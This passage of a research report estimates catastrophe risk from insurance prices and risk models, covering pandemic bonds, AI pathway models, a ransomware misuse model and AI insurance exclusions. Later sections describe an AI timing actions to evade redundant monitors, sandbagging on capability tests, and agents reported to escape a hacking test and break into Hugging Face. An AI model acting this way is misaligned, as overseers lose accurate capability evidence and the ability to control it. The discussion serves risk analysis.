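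The record is also too short to show that the models overestimate losses. There were no losses in 12 of the 22 years, and losses exceeded the modelled amount in five, twice by more than 170%. About three-quarters of the market's exposure is to American hurricanes, according to a 2026 estimate reported by Artemis. The $2.4 billion gap between modelled and actual losses up to 2022 is less than 4% of the value of the bonds outstanding in mid-2026, so a single bad hurricane could close it.

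The models' good track record applies only to natural disasters. *The ILS loss experience* (Lane, 2022), a peer-reviewed study of the same market up to 2020, leaves out the World Trade Center attack because it was man-made. Models of storms and earthquakes can draw on long physical records, which don't exist for terrorism and new technologies.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that covered pandemics, for which there is much less historical data. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it wanted money that it could send quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. It sold $320 million of bonds in two classes, along with $105 million of swaps, which are private contracts on the same terms. Germany, Japan and Australia paid the premiums. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives the modelled figures that investors saw and the final prices.

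| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, three other fevers |
| Bonds sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Modelled yearly chance of a loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Principal lost in 2020 | 16.67% | 100% |

(The World Bank (2017) lists both coupons 0.4 percentage points lower, which would make the multiples slightly smaller.)

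Although these were the first bonds of their kind, investors do not seem to have demanded extra for an unfamiliar risk, which they later did for cyberattacks. Class A had about the average multiple for 2017, and Class B had a lower one. The initial price range for Class B was 12.25% to 13%, and investor demand pushed the price down to 11.5%. The World Bank reported that the sale was oversubscribed by 200%. Pandemic risk was attractive because it had little to do with hurricane risk, and this seems to have outweighed any doubt about the model.

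The payout depended on many conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, laboratories had to confirm more than 20% of the cases, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing exponentially.

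An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo was the first test of the terms. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 people, which was enough for a 60% payout on Class B, but it never met all the other conditions, so investors lost nothing.

COVID-19 met these conditions. In the last week of February 2020, buyers were offering about half of face value for Class B, and by 2 March some offers were as low as 5 cents on the dollar. In April, the modelling firm AIR first calculated that cases in the eligible countries were not growing fast enough to trigger a payout, then found a week later that they had met the growth requirement on 31 March. Class B investors lost everything. Class A investors lost a sixth of their money, the most they could lose to any coronavirus, because the rest of their cover was for influenza. The total payout, including the swaps, was $195.84 million. The World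 Bank let the programme lapse that July.

Traders therefore predicted the Class B payout more than six weeks before AIR confirmed it. Their Class A prices were less sensible. Some buyers offered only 75 to 80 cents, although even the largest possible coronavirus payout would leave the bonds worth about 83 cents. Those bids make sense only if the buyers also feared an influenza pandemic before July or wanted a discount because few others were buying.

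The payout is weak evidence of whether the original model or the original price was more accurate. The model's yearly chance of 9.44% gave Class B a 26% chance of a loss over its three-year life. If the whole 11.5% spread had been expected loss, and a typical payout took the 82% of principal that the model implies, the yearly chance would have been 14% and the three-year chance 36%. Even this highest estimate from the price made a payout only 1.4 times as likely as the model did. On AIR's figures, the donors could expect about $64 million back over three years from their $107.2 million in premiums. They received three times the expected amount, a difference that a single rare event can easily produce.

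The price also reflected the terms of the contract rather than the general risk of a pandemic. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than a thousand people, and Class A investors lost the same amount in the worst pandemic in a century as they could have lost in a far smaller coronavirus outbreak. No one could have used either coupon to calculate the probability of a pandemic that killed a million people.

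Medders and Schwarcz argue that the bonds were not a fair market test because government donations subsidised them. That objection applies mainly to the buyers of the cover, who were spending aid money and might have accepted a high price. The investors were risking their own money, so they had a strong incentive to demand a higher return if they thought AIR's risk estimates were too low.

### Prices that start from the model

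The investors had little information besides AIR's figures. AIR was the only modeller for the pandemic bonds, and it also decided whether an outbreak had met the conditions. Other catastrophe bonds work in much the same way. The Global Risk Institute's *CAT Bond* explains that investors receive the terms of the bond along with the probability of any loss, the probability of a total loss and the expected loss, and then decide what spread to accept.

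The price is therefore not an independent check on the model. *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing* (2024) finds a strong correlation between spread and modelled expected loss across 765 bonds. This doesn't show that the models are right, because the same correlation would appear if investors multiplied the published figure by two or three regardless of its accuracy. On the line that Bodoff and Gan fitted to hurricane bonds, the spread is about 8.1% for an expected loss of 2% and about 5.7% for an expected loss of 1%. If a modelling firm halved its estimate from 2% to 1% and investors accepted the change, the spread would fall by nearly a third even if the actual hurricane risk stayed the same.

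Engineers would call this a common-cause failure. If AIR had missed some way for an epidemic to spread, the omission would have lowered its estimate of the expected loss, which in turn would have lowered the coupon. Comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

Investors who distrust a model also have few ways to affect the price. If they decline to buy, the investors who accept the model set the price. In most bond markets, a sceptic could borrow an overpriced bond, sell it and buy it back later for less. Lane and Beckwith knew of no market for borrowing catastrophe bonds, and found that investors seldom used the available alternatives. Nobody can trade hurricanes or epidemics, so there is no underlying price that traders could use to correct a mispriced bond.

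The multiple is the part of the price that could contain independent information. Investors who think a model is too optimistic can demand four times its expected loss instead of two. But the multiple also depends on the supply of capital, recent losses and what else investors own, and in 2017 those factors made an untested pandemic model look as trustworthy as a hurricane model. A better test would check whether bonds with unusually high multiples later lost more than the models predicted. The market-wide totals from Lane and Beckwith are not detailed enough for this test.

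Prices are more independent as estimates of risk where no model exists. The nuclear pool drew up its 1973 premium schedule before the Reactor Safety Study came out, so its figures were an independent estimate. The insurers who provided terrorism cover for free also had no model to copy.

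## Fault trees and pathway models for AI catastrophe

Researchers have used fault trees and causal chains to model AI catastrophe since at least 2017. The early models concern the permanent loss of human control over AI and depend almost entirely on judgment. The most detailed recent models concern cybercrime, for which there are some data. In the one model described in full, the modellers estimate yearly losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

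### A fault tree and a six-step chain

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree whose top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. In their pathway, an AI repeatedly improves its own design until it reaches that level. The top event happens only if somebody builds such an AI and safety measures fail. Barrett and Baum offered the tree as a structure for later quantitative work and did not estimate the probability of the top event.

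In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks a similar catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, given that all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
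| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each step's probability is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent. A 5% chance spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070 is about 0.1% a year.

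Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to several steps can produce an increase of that size. If each of the first five probabilities were a seventh higher, so that 65% became 74% and 40% became 46%, the overall estimate would be 10%. The first two steps also look much more likely than they did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both steps are certain, the other four probabilities multiply to about 10%.

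The chain is a single path, equivalent to one cut set in a fault tree. It leaves out other paths, such as those that begin with human misuse, which would add to the total probability of catastrophe.

### Probability bands for systems without components

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reactor-style fault tree suits AI poorly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find a failure rate for each, and combine the rates. Neural networks do not divide into parts like these, and their behaviour changes whenever developers retrain them. An AI system might also find an unanticipated way to meet its objective, which a fault tree drawn beforehand would omit.

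The framework replaces components with "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors work through this list to avoid modeling only the dangers people already discuss. They trace possible harms forward from each aspect, as in an event tree, and then trace back from each harm to the aspects that would make it possible, as in a fault tree.

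With no failure record to draw on, the assessors place likelihood and severity in bands about an order of magnitude wide instead of giving exact figures. Murray and colleagues summarise the formula for likelihood as:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three factors are 50%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.05%. If each of the last two could lie anywhere in a tenfold band around its estimate, the result could range from 0.005% to 0.5%. That hundredfold range is wider than the fiftyfold gap between the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 for reactors and the engineers' figure of 1 in 20,000. The bands fairly reflect how little anyone knows, but a market price would rarely be inconsistent with estimates this coarse.

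### A ransomware model without AI

Murray and colleagues' method covers a few scenarios, but it breaks each one into steps that an expert can estimate separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. The paper sets out one in full, a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands money.

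The modellers first estimated the damage such gangs would do without useful help from AI. They multiplied four factors:

- **Gangs.** They assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, and took about 200 of these to be gangs of the right size. Of those, they took 40% to target companies of this size, 40% of the remainder to both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of what was left to break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.
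- **Attempts.** A gang's working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year. Two other calculations, which worked back from a number of successful attacks, gave 350 and 400. The modellers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.
- **Success.** The attack has to pass through eleven stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Two stages of preparation count as certain. The other nine include gaining administrator privileges (70%), moving to other machines (65%) and encrypting the files (80%), and together they multiply to 6.4%.
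- **Damage.** Recovery costs the company $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000.

The result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The modellers compared part of this result with real data. On these figures, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 individual affiliates earned at the same rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The comparison supports the product of the factors more than each factor separately, since gangs that made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often would collect the same amount.

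### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

There is hardly any direct evidence of how much AI changes each factor, so the modellers used scores on two benchmarks as a substitute. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The modellers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each and matched each factor in the ransomware model to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

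They then approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For each estimate, the experts assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, then estimated one factor for criminals with full access to that AI. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made 50 estimates, each with a lowest and highest plausible value. The experts revised their figures after a discussion led by experienced forecasters. A simulation then drew values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them.

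Some benchmarks are poorly matched to the factors they represent. Cybench's cryptography puzzles represent both the outcome of ransom negotiations and the size of the ransom, and Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The experts took weeks or months on one risk model, so for the other eight the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five security specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model. The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets where available.

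| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Gaining administrator privileges | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |
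| Total yearly damage | – | $103m ($9m–1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–2.9bn) |

The estimates of $103 million with the AI of 2025 and $102 million without AI were calculated differently, so their similarity does not show that AI added nothing. The $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail. Both are well below the average. A rough average for each factor is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5 gangs instead of 10. Using such averages for gangs, attempts and damage raises the estimate without AI to about $180 million.

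Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that the AI of 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to make attackers less dangerous. The reason given by the simulated experts was that clumsy tools would slow skilled criminals. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI. This cut off the upper tail and lowered the average, so part of the decrease is an artefact of the method.

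The human experts expected AI to increase ransomware damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the numbers of gangs and attempts and of dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. If the estimates for gangs, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37.

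Even the simulated experts' range for the AI of 2025 spans a factor of 200, while solving both benchmarks only doubles the most likely damage. The modellers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but recommend using the estimates to compare scenarios and choose which defences to strengthen. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study also trusted its ranking of accidents more than its probabilities.

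These totals estimate average yearly damage, not the probability of a catastrophe, and their ranges describe uncertainty about that average. A 5% chance that the average exceeds $1.7 billion is therefore not a 5% chance of losing $1.7 billion in one year. The damage also consists of many small losses. Without AI, the model implies about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each. An insurer could compare those figures with ordinary ransomware premiums, but they are of little use for pricing cover against a single enormous loss.

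### Missing paths and underestimated steps

The nine cyber models leave out most of the 560 scenarios that can be made by combining the available categories of attacker, target and method, though many of those scenarios are unrealistic. The modellers favoured kinds of attack that had happened before. Experts told them that AI might produce entirely new kinds, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars with AI-written worms. Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for a one-year forecast of ransomware, but it would not justify leaving new kinds of attack out of a forecast to 2070.

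A model can also omit paths within a scenario. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they do. If a modeller divides that question into particular methods of entry, any method left off the list gets a probability of zero. Risk modellers can allow for this with a "leak" term, an extra probability for unlisted causes. If two listed paths each have a 1% chance, an OR gate gives about 2%, and a leak of 1% would raise that to about 3%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have not included every path.

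Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop where experts suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Reactor studies had the same problem of completeness, but reactor engineers at least had a fixed design to search. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

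Long chains can also make an estimate too low. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and multiplying the steps compounds these underestimates. If the modellers set the probability of each of the nine uncertain stages of the ransomware attack at 90% of its correct value, the product would be 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its correct value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's chain. By the fifth step, readers have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and they can easily slip back into judging the step by present conditions.

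The ransomware model is partly protected from this error because the modellers could compare its final estimate with actual ransom payments. Nobody can make that comparison for a chain that ends in human disempowerment, so a consistent bias in its steps would go undetected.

Correlation between steps has a similar effect. Workshop participants expected an AI that is good at writing malware to be good at evading detection too. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of passing each of nine stages and the other half have a 50% chance. Multiplying the average chance per stage, 70%, across all nine stages gives a 4% chance of success. But the skilled half succeed 39% of the time and the others almost never, so the overall success rate is 19%, nearly five times higher.

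Asking experts for conditional probabilities should correct for this, as long as they remember at every stage who is left. Attackers who reach the eighth stage, for example, are mostly the skilled ones. Murray and colleagues also condition each step on the AI's benchmark score, which accounts for some of the correlation, and they take all the values in each simulation run from the same expert. They do not model how more criminals tend to attempt an attack as its chance of success rises, which would increase the average damage. Estimating the link between every pair of factors takes a lot of work, since ten factors have 45 pairs.

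Finally, the experts estimated uncertainty around an average attack but not how much worse the worst attacks could be. The modellers accept that this probably makes the total too low if a few very large losses account for much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Reasons an estimate could be too high

Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of a suspension for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

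Breaking a scenario into steps protects against this mistake, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors. But multiplying also compounds any underestimates of the individual steps. Asking experts for the probability of the whole scenario as well as for each step would show how much their direct estimate differs from the product, though not which is correct.

The cyber models also omit some things that would reduce the damage. They assume criminals have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people still get around the safeguards on leading models. If safeguards stopped half of the criminals, the damage that AI adds would fall by roughly half. The models also leave out any improvement in companies' defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions are plausible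 for small companies in 2025 but less so over longer periods. They raise the estimated damage, which partly offsets the missing paths.

### Models that go out of date

A fault tree for a reactor can remain useful for years, but the capabilities that an AI risk model takes as inputs may change within months. In the cyber models, the best AI of October 2025 solves 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Developers have released much stronger systems since. The mapping from benchmark scores to risk can accommodate some progress, because the experts also estimated the risk from an AI that solves every task. Once an AI reaches that level, further improvement doesn't change its score, so the estimated risk stays the same.

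Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models are static in another sense, because they describe one route of attack against defences that do not respond. Real attackers and defenders react to each other, sometimes within hours. A model could include those reactions, but it would need many more uncertain estimates. The alternative is to rebuild the model often, and the workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do that.

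Rapid progress allows some predictions to be tested sooner. Murray and colleagues report that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. The model is probably wrong if no rise appears, but a rise would be weaker evidence in its favor, because AI capabilities and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

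### Components that act strategically

A pump cannot time its failure for when its backup is down, but an AI might be able to. Suppose two monitoring systems watch an AI, and each is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An ordinary fault would go unnoticed only if it occurred during those 53 minutes, but an AI that was trying to evade detection and could tell when monitoring was off would wait until both systems were down. Multiplying the two outage rates therefore overstates how well redundant monitoring protects against such an AI.

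An AI might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Every model of this kind uses benchmark scores as inputs, so Murray and colleagues describe hidden capability as a huge common cause of underestimation across them. They expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter once a model includes it. So far, they have left it out of their own models and assumed that the test results are accurate.

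Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is hiding abilities that make the true risk ten times the estimate, and that the estimate is otherwise correct. The expected risk is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 times the estimate. Averaging more risk models would not remove this error, because they would all use the same false scores.

The effect may be small for ransomware, where people choose the targets and use the AI as a tool. It matters most for loss of control, the subject of Barrett and Baum's tree and Carlsmith's chain. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, but have so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control also has no equivalent of the estimate without AI, because it cannot happen if there is no AI.

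### Who supplies the inputs

The expert judgments in these models vary in quality. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability on one factor. Experts whose answers were further from the group's should have been less certain, but the correlation between distance and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. In a more encouraging small test of the review process, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that a specialist can spot a bad figure for a familiar kind of crime, but nobody has comparable experience of AI takeover.

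Simulated experts are cheaper than human ones, but they make the method partly circular, since one AI system estimates the danger from others like it. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might bias such estimates, perhaps strategically. The nine human experts and the simulated ones also saw the same benchmarks and the same baseline estimates for the case without AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies.

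Developers control many of the other inputs, including test results, records of misuse and the pace of their own research. In November 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR found that a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had understated how much AI was accelerating research.

The rate of progress affects many steps of a pathway model at once, because it determines how soon a dangerous capability arrives and how long developers and governments have to prepare. If a modeller expects a capability in four years and progress is twice as fast, it arrives in two, and safeguards are less likely to be ready. One underestimate of this kind would not show that developers usually err in this direction, but a company has commercial reasons to present its products as safe, just as the Atomic Energy Commission had reasons to want a reassuring reactor study.

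In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. The auditors could check a developer's inputs only if the developer gave them its internal data. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often lack access even to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

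## What insurers charge for AI risk and what they exclude

Insurers find it as hard as outside researchers do to see inside AI systems, so many have asked regulators for permission to stop covering AI. A few specialist insurers sell AI policies, but the limits are far too low to cover a catastrophe. The clearest indication of what catastrophe cover might cost comes from private conversations in which insurers discussed a hypothetical policy.

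### Cover on sale in late 2026

Most businesses have insurance that covers AI losses only because nothing in the policy wording excludes them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Insurers don't charge separately for this cover. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a survey of the market by the think tank CSIS. The premiums therefore imply a probability of zero for AI losses, as they did for terrorism before 2001.

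A small group of insurers and start-ups sells explicit cover. The details below come from CSIS.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and client agree the target in advance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Risks from AI agents | Up to $50 million, after certification |
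| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own models |

The companies that build the most advanced models need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for such companies. The largest liability policies for airlines and nuclear operators run to a few billion dollars. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident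 could exceed what insurers are able to pay. This warning is about the size of the loss and doesn't indicate how likely such an incident is.

### The wording of the exclusions

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

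The forms apply to any harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's limit.

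More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A filing does not commit an insurer to using the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Lucas reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

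These exclusions barely change the cover available for a catastrophe, because policies already provided hardly any. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Since the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over several days without human instruction, and that standard cyber policies did not make clear who was liable. For example, a policy might cover damage by a "user" but define a user as an employee or contractor, and an AI agent is neither.

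The main change so far has been to policy wording. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their cyber policies. One question is whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. It confirmed this work on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, although CSIS presents the exclusions as a reaction to the summer's incidents.

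Legal liability for AI has since become more contentious. The Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, but who will pay remains unclear (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case may help settle when a developer is liable for what its agents do, but it is too recent to have affected prices.

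New sellers are also entering the market. A start-up called Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). None of the summer's break-ins caused substantial damage, so insurers still have no large loss of this kind to base prices on.

### What an exclusion reveals

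An insurer might exclude a risk because it thinks claims are very likely, because too many claims could arrive at once, because it has no idea how likely claims are, or because nobody knows how courts will rule. Only the first reason is evidence of a high probability.

If insurers simply expected many claims, they could raise their prices. The specialists will risk up to $50 million on a single client, which suggests that they don't see large claims as almost certain, at least for clients they have vetted. Lawsuits are becoming more common, and in Testudo's data the cumulative number of American cases involving generative AI rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. An insurer could reasonably want to avoid those cases without having any view about catastrophes.

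Correlated losses can make a risk uninsurable even when its probability is low. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a total loss. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and rarely more than twenty. If all the companies use the same AI model and only a failure of that model can cause a loss, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion. At the 3.33% a year that Bodoff and Gan estimated for capital behind hurricane bonds, that would cost $333 million a year, or 33 times the expected claims.

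Kalinich called this the industry's main worry and said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. In a smaller example from Lyons, a badly calibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. If correlation is the main reason for the exclusions, insurers should be willing to cover single clients up to modest limits, and should return to the market if a government agrees to pay for the largest losses. Insurers already offer limited single-client cover on a small scale.

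By contrast, an insurer deterred by ambiguity, meaning that it doesn't know the probability, should be willing to cover systems it can test. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and AIUC requires its clients to pass quarterly tests by outside evaluators. When Lloyd's insurers surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, most responses were based on opinion instead of data, partly because insurers collect little information about how clients use AI.

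AXA XL refuses to cover companies that use somebody else's model. CSIS attributes this to the difficulty of inspecting a model that the client did not build, but correlated losses could also explain it, because these clients are the most likely to share a model with thousands of others. If AXA XL still refused to cover a user of ChatGPT after a thorough audit, correlation would be the more likely reason.

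Legal uncertainty should matter most for liability cover, which depends on what a court decides, and least for policies that pay out based on a measurement. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies of this second kind, which pay when an AI system misses its performance target. If legal uncertainty is why insurers have withdrawn liability cover, they should offer it again once courts or legislators settle who is responsible, even if the technology is no safer.

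An insurer's choice among ISO's three forms could also indicate which AI risks worry it. An insurer that adopts only CG 40 48 is worried about defamation and similar claims but is still willing to cover injuries caused by AI. An insurer worried about physical disasters would choose one of the other two forms. Data on which forms insurers adopt would be more useful than the total number of filings. The total also overstates how many independent judgments insurers have made, because most of them copied the same three templates.

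Some exclusions may have nothing to do with the size of the risk. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, compares the process to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers removed cyber losses from ordinary policies and created a new product to cover them. An insurer doing the same with AI would exclude it from ordinary policies even if it expected the new product to be very profitable.

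### A price for frontier developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports what insurers told its author, Trout, about a policy that the law would require frontier developers to buy. The policy would cover specified catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and chemical or biological harm. For a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars, a few large specialist insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Trout expects that insurers would not offer enough cover for a limit much above $500 million.

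This price is unusually high. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber policies and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability. The nuclear pool charged 0.26% in 1973 and about 0.22% in 2024, so the price for AI would be 23 to 45 times higher.

On a $300 million policy, the premium would be $18 million to $30 million a year. If 58% of it went to claims, as Denenberg assumed for reactors, $10.4 million to $17.4 million would be left for them:

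0.06 × 0.58 ≈ 3.5% and 0.10 × 0.58 = 5.8%

The premium implies a yearly chance of between 1 in 29 and 1 in 17 that covered claims against one frontier developer would use up the whole limit. If a typical claim used only half the limit, the same premium would imply a 7% to 12% yearly chance of a claim.

The loading is probably higher than Denenberg's, because the risk is new, hard to estimate and potentially very large. Using loadings from the catastrophe bond market gives much lower probabilities.

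| Basis for the loading | Price of 6% | Price of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 42%, Denenberg's figure for reactors | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Bodoff and Gan's line for hurricane bonds | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Average multiple on cyber bonds in late 2025 (6.49) | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Multiple on Beazley's 2024 cyber bond (10.71) | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The implied probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.8% a year. Even that range makes the price look more reliable than it is, because nobody has traded at it. The insurers were answering a hypothetical question and would lose no money if they answered badly. They were also discussing customers who would be legally required to buy, which tends to raise prices. However, Trout suggests elsewhere in the paper that insurers left to themselves might demand more than 10%.

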